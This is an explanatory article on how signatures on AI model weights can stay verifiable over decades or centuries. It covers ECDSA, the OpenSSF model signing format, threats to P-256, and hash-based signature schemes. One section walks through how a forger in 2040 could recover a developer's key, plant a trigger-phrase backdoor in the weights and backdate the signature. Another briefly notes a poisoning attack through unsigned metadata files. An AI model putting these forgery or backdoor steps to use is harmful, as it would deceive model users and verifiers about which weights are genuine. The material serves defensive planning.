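# Keeping digital signatures on AI model weights valid over very long periods

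## What does a signature on model weights prove, and why does the proof expire?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its developer sets during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and developers distribute them as ordinary files. To sign these files, the developer uses a secret key to compute a short piece of data, called a digital signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the files are bit for bit the ones that the holder of the secret key signed, no matter how many times they have been copied since.

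Software publishers have signed their releases for decades. Model publishers started later, and a common format for model signatures dates only from 2025. A signature is easy to check in the week after release but not fifty years later, because the check depends on certificates that expire, organisations that may have closed, and mathematical problems that someone may have solved by then. Ordinary software already has this problem. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its own engineering work, gives the example of a program that stays in use for 20 years while its signature may become untrustworthy within 10.

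A court may need to check a model long after it was signed to establish which version made a decision, or a historian may want the real 2026 model and not a doctored copy. A larger reason is that institutions may want to keep AI systems unchanged for very long periods. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, far into the future, and to build AI-based institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Error-correcting codes and spare copies protect stored weights against decay, but not against someone who replaces every copy with a slightly different model. An institution that wants its AI systems to stay the same, or a society that wants to check whether they have, needs a way to tell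 the original from a substitute after everyone who installed the original is dead.

Suppose a developer releases a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2 TB in total. The developer signs it in December 2026 with a scheme called ECDSA P-256. One person wants to check the signature in 2076, and another in 2526.

### Digests, keys and certificates

Signature schemes work on small inputs, so the signer first reduces the data to a digest: the short fixed-length output of a hash function. SHA-256, the hash function in this case, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different result. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and no limit on the number of files, so different files with the same digest must exist. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. Cryptographers distinguish three versions of that requirement:

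- *Preimage resistance*: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given a file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even with a free choice of both.

Collisions are much easier to find than preimages or second preimages. An attacker who hashes q files has about q²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely at around 2¹²⁸ files. Finding a preimage or a second preimage by trial and error takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. For published weights, preimage resistance hardly matters, since the attacker already has the file. Second-preimage resistance stops an outsider from swapping the weights under an existing signature. Collision resistance matters when the attacker can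 influence the file before the developer signs it. For example, a contractor could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, let the developer sign the harmless one, and ship the harmful one.

The signature ties a digest to a key. ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, does arithmetic with points on a curve. P-256 is one particular curve, standardised by the US agency NIST, with a fixed starting point G whose multiples run through n different points, n being a prime close to 2²⁵⁶. The signer's private key is a secret whole number d. The public key is the point Q = dG, that is, G added to itself d times. To sign a digest h, the signer picks a fresh secret number k and computes

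r = the x-coordinate of kG (mod n)

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) (mod n)

The signature is the pair (r, s), which takes 64 bytes. The verifier has h, Q and the signature, but not d or k. It computes the point s⁻¹hG + s⁻¹rQ. Because Q = dG, this equals s⁻¹(h + rd)G, which is kG, so its x-coordinate must match r. A forger would try to compute d from Q. Pollard's rho method, the standard attack on ordinary computers, needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to do this, while a large quantum computer would need far fewer.

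These equations depend on the file only through its digest h, so the signature is valid for any file with the same digest. They don't include time, so a verifier can't use them to tell a signature made in 2026 from one made with the same key in 2076.

The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that links a key to a name for a stated period, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof. Browsers and operating systems ship with a list of trust anchors. If a private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate before its end date, either by adding it to a published list or by reporting the revocation through a live server that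 answers queries. Authorities may drop a revoked certificate from the list after it expires, so the record of a revocation can disappear long before people stop needing to check the signatures it affects.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The usual way to sign a model comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the file format in June. The code is part of Sigstore, an open-source project that issues signing certificates and keeps a public log of their use.

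Signing starts with hashing every file in the model's directory. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, the default is SHA-256 with one digest per file. The signer can choose BLAKE2 or BLAKE3 instead, or split large files into 1 GB shards and hash those in parallel. Hashing is the slow part of signing, taking 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) for the example model at 2 GB a second.

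The software then lists each file's path and digest in a manifest. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, recommended weight files of around 20 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). At that size, the example has 100 weight files plus a few small ones, such as configuration files. The weight files' digests total 3,200 bytes. With 1 GB weight files, there would be 2,000 digests totaling 64,000 bytes.

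Red Hat points out that if each file is signed separately, someone could combine genuine files from different releases into a model that nobody ever released, and every signature would still verify. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the same reason for signing one manifest that lists the whole collection. It adds that a user who needs only some of the files can check just those against the manifest.

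The developer then signs the manifest, so the signature directly covers only a few kilobytes and covers the 2 TB of weights indirectly, through the digests in the manifest. An attacker who can defeat SHA-256 can therefore target either those digests or the digest of the manifest itself.

Finally, the software writes a bundle, a small separate file that holds the manifest, the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check them. The developer does not have to alter or repackage the weights. This helps archives because anyone can later add more evidence beside the weights without changing them.

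To check a model, the verifier's software tests the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's engineers signed a small IBM model and then deleted its configuration file. When they ran the check again, it failed with a signature mismatch.

Signers have a choice of keys, and the choice decides what a verifier has to know in advance.

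| Key option | What the bundle holds for checking | What the verifier must bring |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | A short-lived certificate and an entry from the public log, with its time | The signer's expected identity, the service that vouched for it, and Sigstore's own trust anchors |
| Certificate | The certificate chain | The trust anchor at the top of the chain |
| Bare key | The public key | The same public key, from a source the verifier trusts |

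The code signs through Sigstore by default, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*. The developer logs in with, say, a Google or GitHub account, and the service issues a certificate for that identity. Verification has no default because, according to Sigstore's *model_signing* overview, there are "no sensible defaults" for it. This is right, since a bundle cannot establish by itself whom the verifier should trust. Someone in 2526 will have to know from another source which developer and which key to expect.

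Trail of Bits describes ECDSA P-256 with SHA-256 as hard-coded through most of Sigstore to avoid the security holes that come with letting users mix algorithms. The firm has since helped add other options and has written trial versions of two schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Developers who use their own keys choose the curve. The instructions in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) use a P-256 key as their example and list P-256, P-384 and P-521 as accepted for keys inside dedicated hardware. All of these are elliptic curves, so an efficient way to compute d from Q would break any of them.

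NVIDIA, the most prominent user, has signed every model of its own in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all the published versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though its *Signature verification* page still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers are adopting signing, but whoever downloads and runs the models still has to check the signatures by hand. Publishers also often sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata files this leaves unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

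### Four claims that one signature seems to make

CoSAI reduces a basic model signature to the claim that a certain identity attests that a model has a certain digest. People tend to take a signature as proof of more than that. The differences matter over long periods because the claims depend on different things and fail at different times.

Checking that **the bits are unchanged** requires only a secure hash function and the right manifest. An encrypted connection protects a download only in transit, as Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, whereas a digest also protects the file on disk. This check doesn't strictly need a signature. If the developer printed the manifest's digest in a newspaper in 2026, anyone with a copy could check the weights in 2076, even if ECDSA had been insecure for decades.

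Proving that **a given party signed the weights** also requires a sound signature scheme, a key that stayed secret, and something that links the key to a name. Even then, the signature shows only that someone with access to the key signed this manifest. An insider could have altered the weights between the end of training and signing, which is why CoSAI wants developers to sign as early as possible. The signature is also not evidence that the model is accurate, fair or robust.

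A signature does not prove that **the weights existed by a given date**, because the signer can write any date into the metadata. Proving the date requires a timestamp, a token in which someone other than the signer vouches that a digest existed at a stated time. A Sigstore bundle includes the time of the log entry. Red Hat describes a bundle made with a certificate or a bare key as holding only the certificate chain or the key for checking, so such a bundle has no independent evidence of when the developer signed.

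Non-repudiation, which means that **the signer cannot deny the signature**, is the hardest of the four to sustain. A developer who regrets a release can claim that the key had leaked and a thief made the signature, and can even leak the key on purpose to support the claim. To rebut this, the other side needs proof that the signature is older than the supposed leak and a record that the certificate was in good standing when the signature was made. This might matter a great deal to a court in 2076. By 2526, probably nobody will be left to deny the signature, and a verifier will mostly want to know whether these are the weights that were signed, whose they were and how old they are.

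### How the proof lapses

The certificate will normally expire first, and an ordinary company certificate does so within a few years of signing. The signature still satisfies the same equation, but the certificate authority no longer undertakes to vouch for the link between key and name or to report any revocation. Checking software will then reject the certificate chain unless there is evidence that the developer signed before the expiry date. Sigstore is designed around this exception. Its certificates last only long enough to sign one model, and verifiers afterwards rely on the log's evidence of the signing date, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. Expiry therefore does little harm by itself, provided that good evidence of the signing date survives.

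A leaked key is worse, because anyone who copies it can sign altered weights in the developer's name and put any date on the signature. Revoking the certificate warns later verifiers, but without independent evidence of the date, they cannot distinguish the genuine signature of December 2026 from the thief's, and a careful verifier has to reject both.

The records needed for checking can also be lost without an attack. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to fetch the company's certificate from an NVIDIA web server. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page tells them to install a particular version of the software and to confirm that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com, for models up to Granite 4.2. These steps work in 2026. In 2526, they would require an archive that had kept the certificate and either the software or its specification, along with some reason to believe that the email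 address had identified a legitimate signer at a company that may be long gone. By default, the signature covers every file except those belonging to the version-control system Git, so an archive that kept all 2 TB of weights but lost a readme file would fail the standard check, although the digest of each surviving file would still match.

The remaining two ways are algorithm breaks, which make it feasible to find two inputs with the same digest or to forge signatures. The damage from a broken hash function depends largely on which property fails. Researchers published a collision for SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256, in 2017, and Trail of Bits counts certificates that rely on SHA-1 among the signatures that have already become worthless. If someone found a practical collision attack on SHA-256 in 2050, it would not let an outsider replace weights that the developer fixed in 2026, because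 that requires a second preimage, a different input with the same digest as the original. But it would cast doubt on files that could have been created after the attack, so the verifier would again need proof of the date. A second-preimage attack would be far more damaging, because the attacker could put different weights under the genuine signature and every check would pass. Weight files may give such an attacker unusual freedom, since small changes to the last bits of many parameters barely affect how a model behaves.

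If the signature scheme breaks, an attacker can compute the private key from the public key in the bundle or certificate, without having to steal it. The same attack works on certificates further up the chain if their issuers used the same scheme. The attacker can then produce a backdated forgery, a signature made after the break but presented as older. A verifier in 2076 may have two manifests for the example model, both with signatures that satisfy the equation and December 2026 in the metadata, and won't be able to tell from the signatures alone which one the developer made.

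## What threatens the signatures on models released today?

A large quantum computer could compute the private key from the public key for every signature scheme in wide use in 2026, although nobody has built one. A more immediate worry arose in December 2026, when two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### How Shor's algorithm recovers a private key

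The example model has an ECDSA signature, but certificates further up the chain often use RSA, an older scheme. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who learns the primes can compute the private key. In RSA-2048, a common size, N is 2,048 bits long.

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that breaking either scheme comes down to finding how often a certain function repeats. For RSA, the attacker picks a number a and considers its powers a, a², a³ and so on, keeping only the remainder after division by N. The remainders repeat with some period r, the smallest number for which aʳ leaves a remainder of 1. If r is even, then

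(a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1) ≡ 0 (mod N)

so N divides the product of the two brackets. Unless N divides one bracket on its own, each bracket shares a prime with N, and an ordinary computer can extract it at once. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, so r = 4 and a^(r/2) leaves 4. The brackets are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. If a choice of a fails, the attacker tries another, and at least half of the choices work.

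For an elliptic curve, the attacker uses a function of two whole numbers, f(u, v) = uG + vQ. Because Q = dG, this equals (u + vd)G. The result stays the same when u rises by d and v falls by 1, so the function repeats in a pattern that contains the private key d.

An ordinary computer can find the pattern only by evaluating the function until a result repeats, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256. A quantum computer evaluates the function on a superposition of all inputs, then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels out outcomes inconsistent with the pattern. For the curve, the attacker measures a pair of numbers (x, y) with y ≡ xd (mod n) and divides y by x to get d. For RSA, the attacker measures a fraction close to a multiple of 1/r and can work out r from it.

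The attacker needs only the public key. A longer key helps little, because the work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Moving from a 256-bit to a 384-bit curve multiplies the work of Pollard's rho method by 2⁶⁴ but that of Shor's algorithm by only three or four. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives formal proofs of the attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It is uncertain when anyone will have a quantum computer that can run these attacks.

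### How large a machine the attack needs

Errors occur constantly in quantum bits (qubits), so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. The number of physical qubits an attack needs therefore depends on both the algorithm and the error-correcting code. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and 8 hours. In May 2025, Gidney cut the qubit estimate about twentyfold (*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, 2026).

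The estimates of 2026 are lower again, partly because they assume different hardware.

| Date of estimate | Hardware | RSA-2048 | 256-bit curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million qubits, 8 hours | – |
| May 2025 | Superconducting | About 1 million | – |
| March 2026 | Superconducting | – | Under 500,000, minutes |
| Early 2026 | Superconducting, "Pinnacle" design | Under 100,000, nearly a month | Fewer than for RSA-2048 |
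| March 2026 | Single atoms | 67,000 to 102,000 | 19,000 to 26,000 |
| October 2026 | Superconducting "cat" qubits | 22,593, 3.14 days | At most 30,000, 1 hour |

The estimate of half a million physical qubits for curves is probably the most useful for planning. In *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), it corresponds to at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the basic logic steps that use most of the computing resources. That is about 400 physical qubits for each logical one, compared with more than 3,000 in the 2019 estimate for RSA. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) favors a half-million-qubit machine over the much smaller Pinnacle design, because Pinnacle would have to connect each qubit to ten others, some far away on the chip, and would use error-correcting codes that researchers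 have barely simulated. Pinnacle could therefore be harder to build despite being smaller.

The lowest estimates assume other kinds of qubit. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes atoms that the machine can move during the computation, which allows more compact error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes qubits whose circuit design suppresses one of the two main types of error in hardware. Its elliptic-curve estimate is for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, which is the same size as P-256.

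All of these are calculations on paper. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 has 1,121 superconducting qubits, and the half-million design needs more than 400 times as many. A team at Caltech trapped 6,100 atoms as qubits in 2025, about a third of the lowest figure for a 256-bit curve in the table, but did not run an error-corrected computation on them. Machines that could break current cryptography do not yet exist, as Ma notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026), and forecasts differ on whether and when they will. But a signature that someone wants to check in 2076 is at risk if the attack becomes possible at any time in the next fifty years, and the estimate for RSA-2048 has fallen almost 900-fold in seven years.

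### The events of December 2026

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Besides quantum computers, it cited discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government and that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the guidance. New national security acquisitions were already due to require quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

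The next day, Google announced that on March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256. After that date, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), users will see a full-page warning on any website whose certificate depends on such a key. Google gave website operators just over three months to replace their certificates and gave only "increased urgency" as the reason for the haste. Also on December 3, an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, Martin reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

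On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair them. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Both companies moved their own systems' migration up by several years, to the first half of 2027.

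They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say how much an attack would cost. Keeping the methods secret will probably delay other attackers rather than stop them. Researchers withheld the circuits behind the half-million-qubit estimate and published only a proof of the circuits' properties, but by June 2026 others had openly published a construction needing comparable resources.

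The missing dates matter particularly for old signatures, because a verifier needs to know when the break happened to tell whether a signature is older. The announcement gives only the latest possible date, since the weaknesses "have always existed" and someone else may have found them earlier. Some people speculate that the NSA has known of an attack for a decade, but no public evidence supports this.

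### Is P-256 one of the weakened algorithms?

Nobody with direct knowledge has said so publicly. The link is an inference, mostly from the wording of the NSA's advisory and from what other organisations did next.

Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda (2026) argued in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken, or at least much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, pointed out that the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which covers P-256 without naming it. The NSA did not list RSA as a problem, and it accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda reasoned that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not pose a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware,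 and the NSA mentioned none. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory in much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that a reliable source he does not name told him that P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any scheme that is weaker than they had believed, even if attacking it is not yet practical.

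But the advisory is weaker evidence of an attack than it looks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA never said the algorithms on its list were weakened, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems. A list of unapproved algorithms would include P-256 whether or not anyone had found an attack. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had been briefed, at first advised people to assume that RSA was at risk too. He then retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

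Chrome's decision is harder to explain without a weakness in P-256, because Google is not bound by the rules for national security systems and singled out P-256 even though this burdened many website operators. Google may have been briefed, or it may have drawn the same inference as everyone else. Either way, a developer who signs a model in December 2026 and wants the signature to last should assume that P-256 is weaker than its textbook security level.

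*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports speculation that a new algorithm breaks an N-bit elliptic curve in about 2^(N/3) steps instead of 2^(N/2). For P-256 that would mean 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or roughly nine trillion times fewer. Cook estimates that the energy for such an attack would cost around $100 million, within a range of $10 million to $1 billion. If the rumour is true and the cost of computation halves every two years, the same attack would cost about $800,000 in 2040. P-384 would then offer the 128 bits of security that people had expected from P-256.

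### What a forger could do in 2040

Warnings about quantum computers usually concern encryption. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later, once it has a capable quantum computer, and the sender cannot undo the recording. SMBlog notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, so the damage to the agency may already have begun.

A signature on published weights hides nothing. If a user checked the example model's signature in December 2026, when nobody could forge ECDSA signatures, an attack in 2040 does not invalidate that check. The attack harms people who check the signature afterwards, because they can no longer tell a signature made in 2026 from a backdated forgery. The forger need not have recorded or planned anything in 2026. Until ECDSA is broken, the developer can still gather evidence that the genuine signature already exists.

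Suppose that the developer used a company certificate and that by 2040 a forger can compute P-256 private keys, with either a quantum computer or a better classical attack. The forger would:

1. take the public key Q from the certificate in the genuine bundle and compute d;
2. alter one of the model's 100 weight files, for example to make the model behave differently when it meets a certain phrase;
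3. hash the altered file, which takes about 10 seconds, and put the new digest in the manifest;
4. choose a fresh k and compute a new signature (r, s) on the altered manifest;
5. add the developer's genuine certificate and a date in December 2026.

The forger does not have to attack SHA-256 or the certificate authority. A verifier would find that the signature satisfies the verification equation, that every file matches its digest and that a real authority issued the certificate to the real developer. The certificate would have expired, but the genuine bundle contains the same certificate. To see any sign of trouble, the verifier would also need the genuine bundle, whose manifest would differ from the forged one in a single digest.

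A Sigstore bundle would be harder to forge because it also contains a timestamped log entry, and the forger would need the log's private key to fake it. Trail of Bits found P-256 hard-coded through most of Sigstore, so the same attack may well recover that key. A verifier who relied on the bundle alone would then be fooled, but one with an independent copy of the log could see that the entry was missing. The forger could also break a certificate authority's key, if it is weak enough, and then issue certificates in the name of any developer, so a single large computation would allow any number of forgeries.

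### Would anyone believe the forgery?

Robert J. Hansen thinks that such forgeries are no serious threat. In April 2026, a subscriber to the mailing list of GnuPG, a free program for encryption and signing, raised the possibility that someone could forge a signature on a contract and claim it was made 25 years earlier. Hansen (2026), in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, replied that a defence lawyer would point out that nothing in the historical record supports the contract, ask the court for access to the other side's computers, and add that by then anyone could forge signatures under the old algorithm. He wrote that lawyers deal with forged documents all the time and are "pretty good at it".

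He is probably right about a dispute in 2040 over a well-known model. The developer would still have its own records, and thousands of people might have copies of the original from before the break. The owner of a variant that first appeared in 2040 would have trouble explaining where it had been. A model that only a few customers received would be harder to defend, because few outsiders could say what the original weights were.

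The lawyer's argument also works against genuine signatures. Suppose a model caused harm in 2030 and the victims sue in 2040, relying on the developer's signature to prove who released it. The developer can truthfully say that anyone could have made that signature by then. The court would have to decide from emails, invoices and witnesses, and the signature would add almost nothing. Hansen shows that a court can decide a case without the signature, which helps people who are falsely accused but not anyone who needed the signature as proof.

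His objection also assumes that someone is suspicious and has time to investigate. A server that loads any model with a valid signature won't investigate, and the altered model may have been running for months by the time a person does. The operator could configure the server to reject all P-256 signatures, much as Chrome will reject P-256 authorities, but this would lock out the genuine model of 2026 along with the forgery. A website operator can get a new certificate by March 2027, but a developer that has closed can't sign its old models again. If the operator makes an exception for signatures dated before the break, the forger will backdate the forgery, so the server needs evidence of the date that a program can check.

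Using newer signatures on newer models does not remove this threat. Valsorda warns that authentication becomes secure only once a system has no vulnerable trust anchors left. If a developer moves to a post-quantum scheme in 2027 but the server still accepts the old P-256 key so that old models can be verified, a forger can use that key. Some devices may never be able to drop the old key. The NSA warns that the algorithms that check a device's built-in software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

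By 2526, Hansen's lawyer would have no one to question and no computers to search. The absence of a document from the historical record would also no longer be strong evidence of forgery, because after five centuries the record may contain no trace of most genuine documents either. Historians sometimes expose old forgeries from the text alone. In 1440, Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, a decree supposedly from the fourth century that gave the popes authority over the western Roman Empire, used Latin from a much later period. By then the forgery was about 700 years old, and popes had cited it in disputes. Valla could expose it because the forger had to write a whole document in the style of another age. Someone who changes a few of the genuine weights from 2026 doesn't have this problem, because almost everything in the forgery is from 2026.

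## How do hash-based signatures work, and how long could they last?

Cryptographers can build a signature scheme using only a hash function. The example model's signature already depends on a hash function because its manifest lists SHA-256 digests, so signing that manifest with a hash-based scheme adds no new kind of mathematics for someone to break. Shor's algorithm does not help a forger, since a good hash function has no repeating pattern for it to find. The idea is about as old as RSA, and DI Management's *SLH-DSA* traces its parts to Leslie Lamport, Whitfield Diffie and Robert Winternitz.

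### Lamport's one-time signature

In Lamport's scheme, the signer makes 256 pairs of random 32-byte values, one pair for each bit of a SHA-256 digest, and keeps them secret. The public key lists the hashes of all 512 values. To sign a manifest, the signer publishes one value from each pair, the left value if the matching bit of the manifest's digest is 0 and the right value if it is 1. The verifier hashes each published value and compares the result with the public key.

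A forged manifest has a different digest from the signed one. Wherever the two digests differ, the forger needs the value that the signer kept secret. The public key contains only the hash of that value, so the forger has to find a preimage.

The signature takes 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. More seriously, every signature reveals half of the secret values. If the signer uses the key five times, only about 16 positions remain where a forger still lacks a value. About one altered manifest in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, will have a digest needing none of the missing values, and the forger can make that many variants in a moment. Each key can therefore safely sign only once.

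### Winternitz chains

Winternitz made the signature shorter by handling several bits at once. The signer writes the digest in base w, usually 16, so that each digit covers four bits. For each digit, the signer picks a secret value x and hashes it repeatedly to get a chain from H(x) to H¹⁵(x). The last value is public. To sign the digit 6, the signer publishes H⁶(x), and the verifier hashes it nine more times and checks that the result matches H¹⁵(x).

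Anyone can move forward along a chain, so a forger who sees H⁶(x) can compute H⁷(x) and sign the digit 7. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, calculated by subtracting each digit from 15 and adding the results. Raising a digit lowers the checksum, and signing a lower checksum requires going backwards along at least one chain, which again means finding a preimage.

*Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the 32-bit digest 63F1E90B. Its checksum is 9 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 1 + 6 + 15 + 4 = 61, or 3D in hexadecimal, so the signer needs eight chains for the digest and two for the checksum. A forger who wants to sign 73F1E90B can move the first chain from 6 to 7. But the checksum then falls to 60, or 3C, and the forger cannot move the last chain back from 13 to 12.

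A full SHA-256 digest has 256/4 = 64 such digits. Its checksum can be as high as 64 × 15 = 960, which takes three more digits, for a total of 67 chains. The signature contains one 32-byte value from each chain, so it is 2,144 bytes, about a quarter the size of Lamport's. The signer can hash the 67 chain ends together to reduce the one-time public key to 32 bytes.

Longer chains save more space but take more hashing. Cooper and colleagues list the number of chains for four settings, from which the other figures follow:

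| Bits per chain | Chains | Signature (bytes) | Hashes to build all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 8,480 | 265 |
| 2 | 133 | 4,256 | 399 |
| 4 | 67 | 2,144 | 1,005 |
| 8 | 34 | 1,088 | 8,670 |

### Merkle's tree over many keys

With one-time keys alone, a developer would have to get a new public key to every verifier before each release. In 1979, Ralph Merkle showed how one short public key can stand for many one-time keys. Suppose the signer makes eight of them, k₀ to k₇. The signer hashes each key, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest is left. That digest, the root of the hash tree, is the long-term public key.

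To sign with k₂, the signer adds three digests to the Winternitz signature: the hash of k₃, the digest that covers k₀ and k₁, and the digest that covers k₄ to k₇. The verifier computes k₂ from the Winternitz signature, combines it with these three digests on the way up the tree, and checks that the result is the root.

A tree with h levels above its leaves holds 2ʰ keys and adds h digests to each signature. With h = 10, the signer can make 1,024 signatures. Each is 32 × (67 + 10) = 2,464 bytes, plus a counter and a random value. A developer who released one model a week would take almost 20 years to use them up.

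XMSS, specified in 2018, and LMS, specified in 2019, are two standard schemes that work this way, according to NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*. Both add a different prefix to each value before hashing it. Without these prefixes, a forger could compare each guess with the chain values from every published signature at once, so the chance of a match would grow with each release.

### What happens when a signer restores a backup

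XMSS and LMS are stateful, meaning the signer has to record which one-time keys it has used. Suppose the developer signs a model with key 5 on Monday. The server fails on Tuesday, and an engineer restores Sunday's backup, in which key 5 is still unused. The developer then signs the next release with key 5 too. Both signatures verify, and nobody at the company notices the reuse.

A forger who has both bundles can take the lower of the two published links in each chain. If one digit was 6 in the first digest and 2 in the second, the forger starts from H²(x) and can sign any digit from 2 to 15. This also works on the checksum chains, so the checksum no longer rules out every other digest. If the two digests are random, the forger can sign a new digit about 70% of the time, and can sign all 64 digits for an average of about one altered manifest in ten billion. The three checksum digits make the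 search longer, but one graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second. Cooper and colleagues regard forgery after a single reuse as computationally feasible.

Such accidents take little carelessness. An operating system may report that it has saved a file before the data reaches the disk, so a power cut can undo the counter's last update after the signature has gone out. Cooper and colleagues therefore require signers to keep the private key in a dedicated hardware module. The module must store the new counter before releasing a signature and must never export the key, even encrypted.

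That rule prevents reuse but also backups, and few hardware modules are likely to work for fifty years. Cooper and colleagues suggest spreading the keys over several modules with two levels of trees, in which the one-time keys of a top tree sign the roots of lower trees. In their example, a signer needs at most 10,000 signatures. The signer creates the top tree and ten lower trees in one module and ten more lower trees in another, then uses the top tree to sign all 20 roots at the start. Each lower tree has 1,024 keys, so either module can supply all the signatures if the other fails.

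A company that takes over the developer's signing in 2050 would face the same difficulty. Under NIST's rule, the developer would have to hand over the module itself. If it could pass on a copy of the key instead, both companies could use the same one-time key if a forgotten copy remained at the developer. The developer could set aside a lower tree for a successor, but only if it planned for one from the start.

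*Update on SP 800-208* (Moody, 2024) announced that NIST planned to revise the rule so that signers could export keys with some safeguards. In the discussion that followed, Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked why anyone should make stateful schemes easier to use when a stateless one was now available. Jeff Andersen replied that the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems did not allow the stateless one. That is a good reason for a government supplier to use a stateful scheme, but a model publisher outside that market can choose either kind, which makes Sorce's question hard to answer.

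### SLH-DSA, which needs no record

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (FIPS 205, 2024) specifies the stateless scheme, SLH-DSA. The scheme has so many keys that the signer can pick one at random for each signature. SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s, a version with 32-byte values and relatively small signatures, has 2⁶⁴ keys for signing messages.

Nobody could compute a single tree over 2⁶⁴ keys, so SLH-DSA stacks smaller trees in layers. This version has eight layers, and each tree has 256 Winternitz keys. The keys in the top tree sign the roots of the 256 trees below it, the keys in each of those trees sign the roots of 256 more, and so on. The signer derives every secret value from one 32-byte seed and computes only the eight trees that a particular signature needs.

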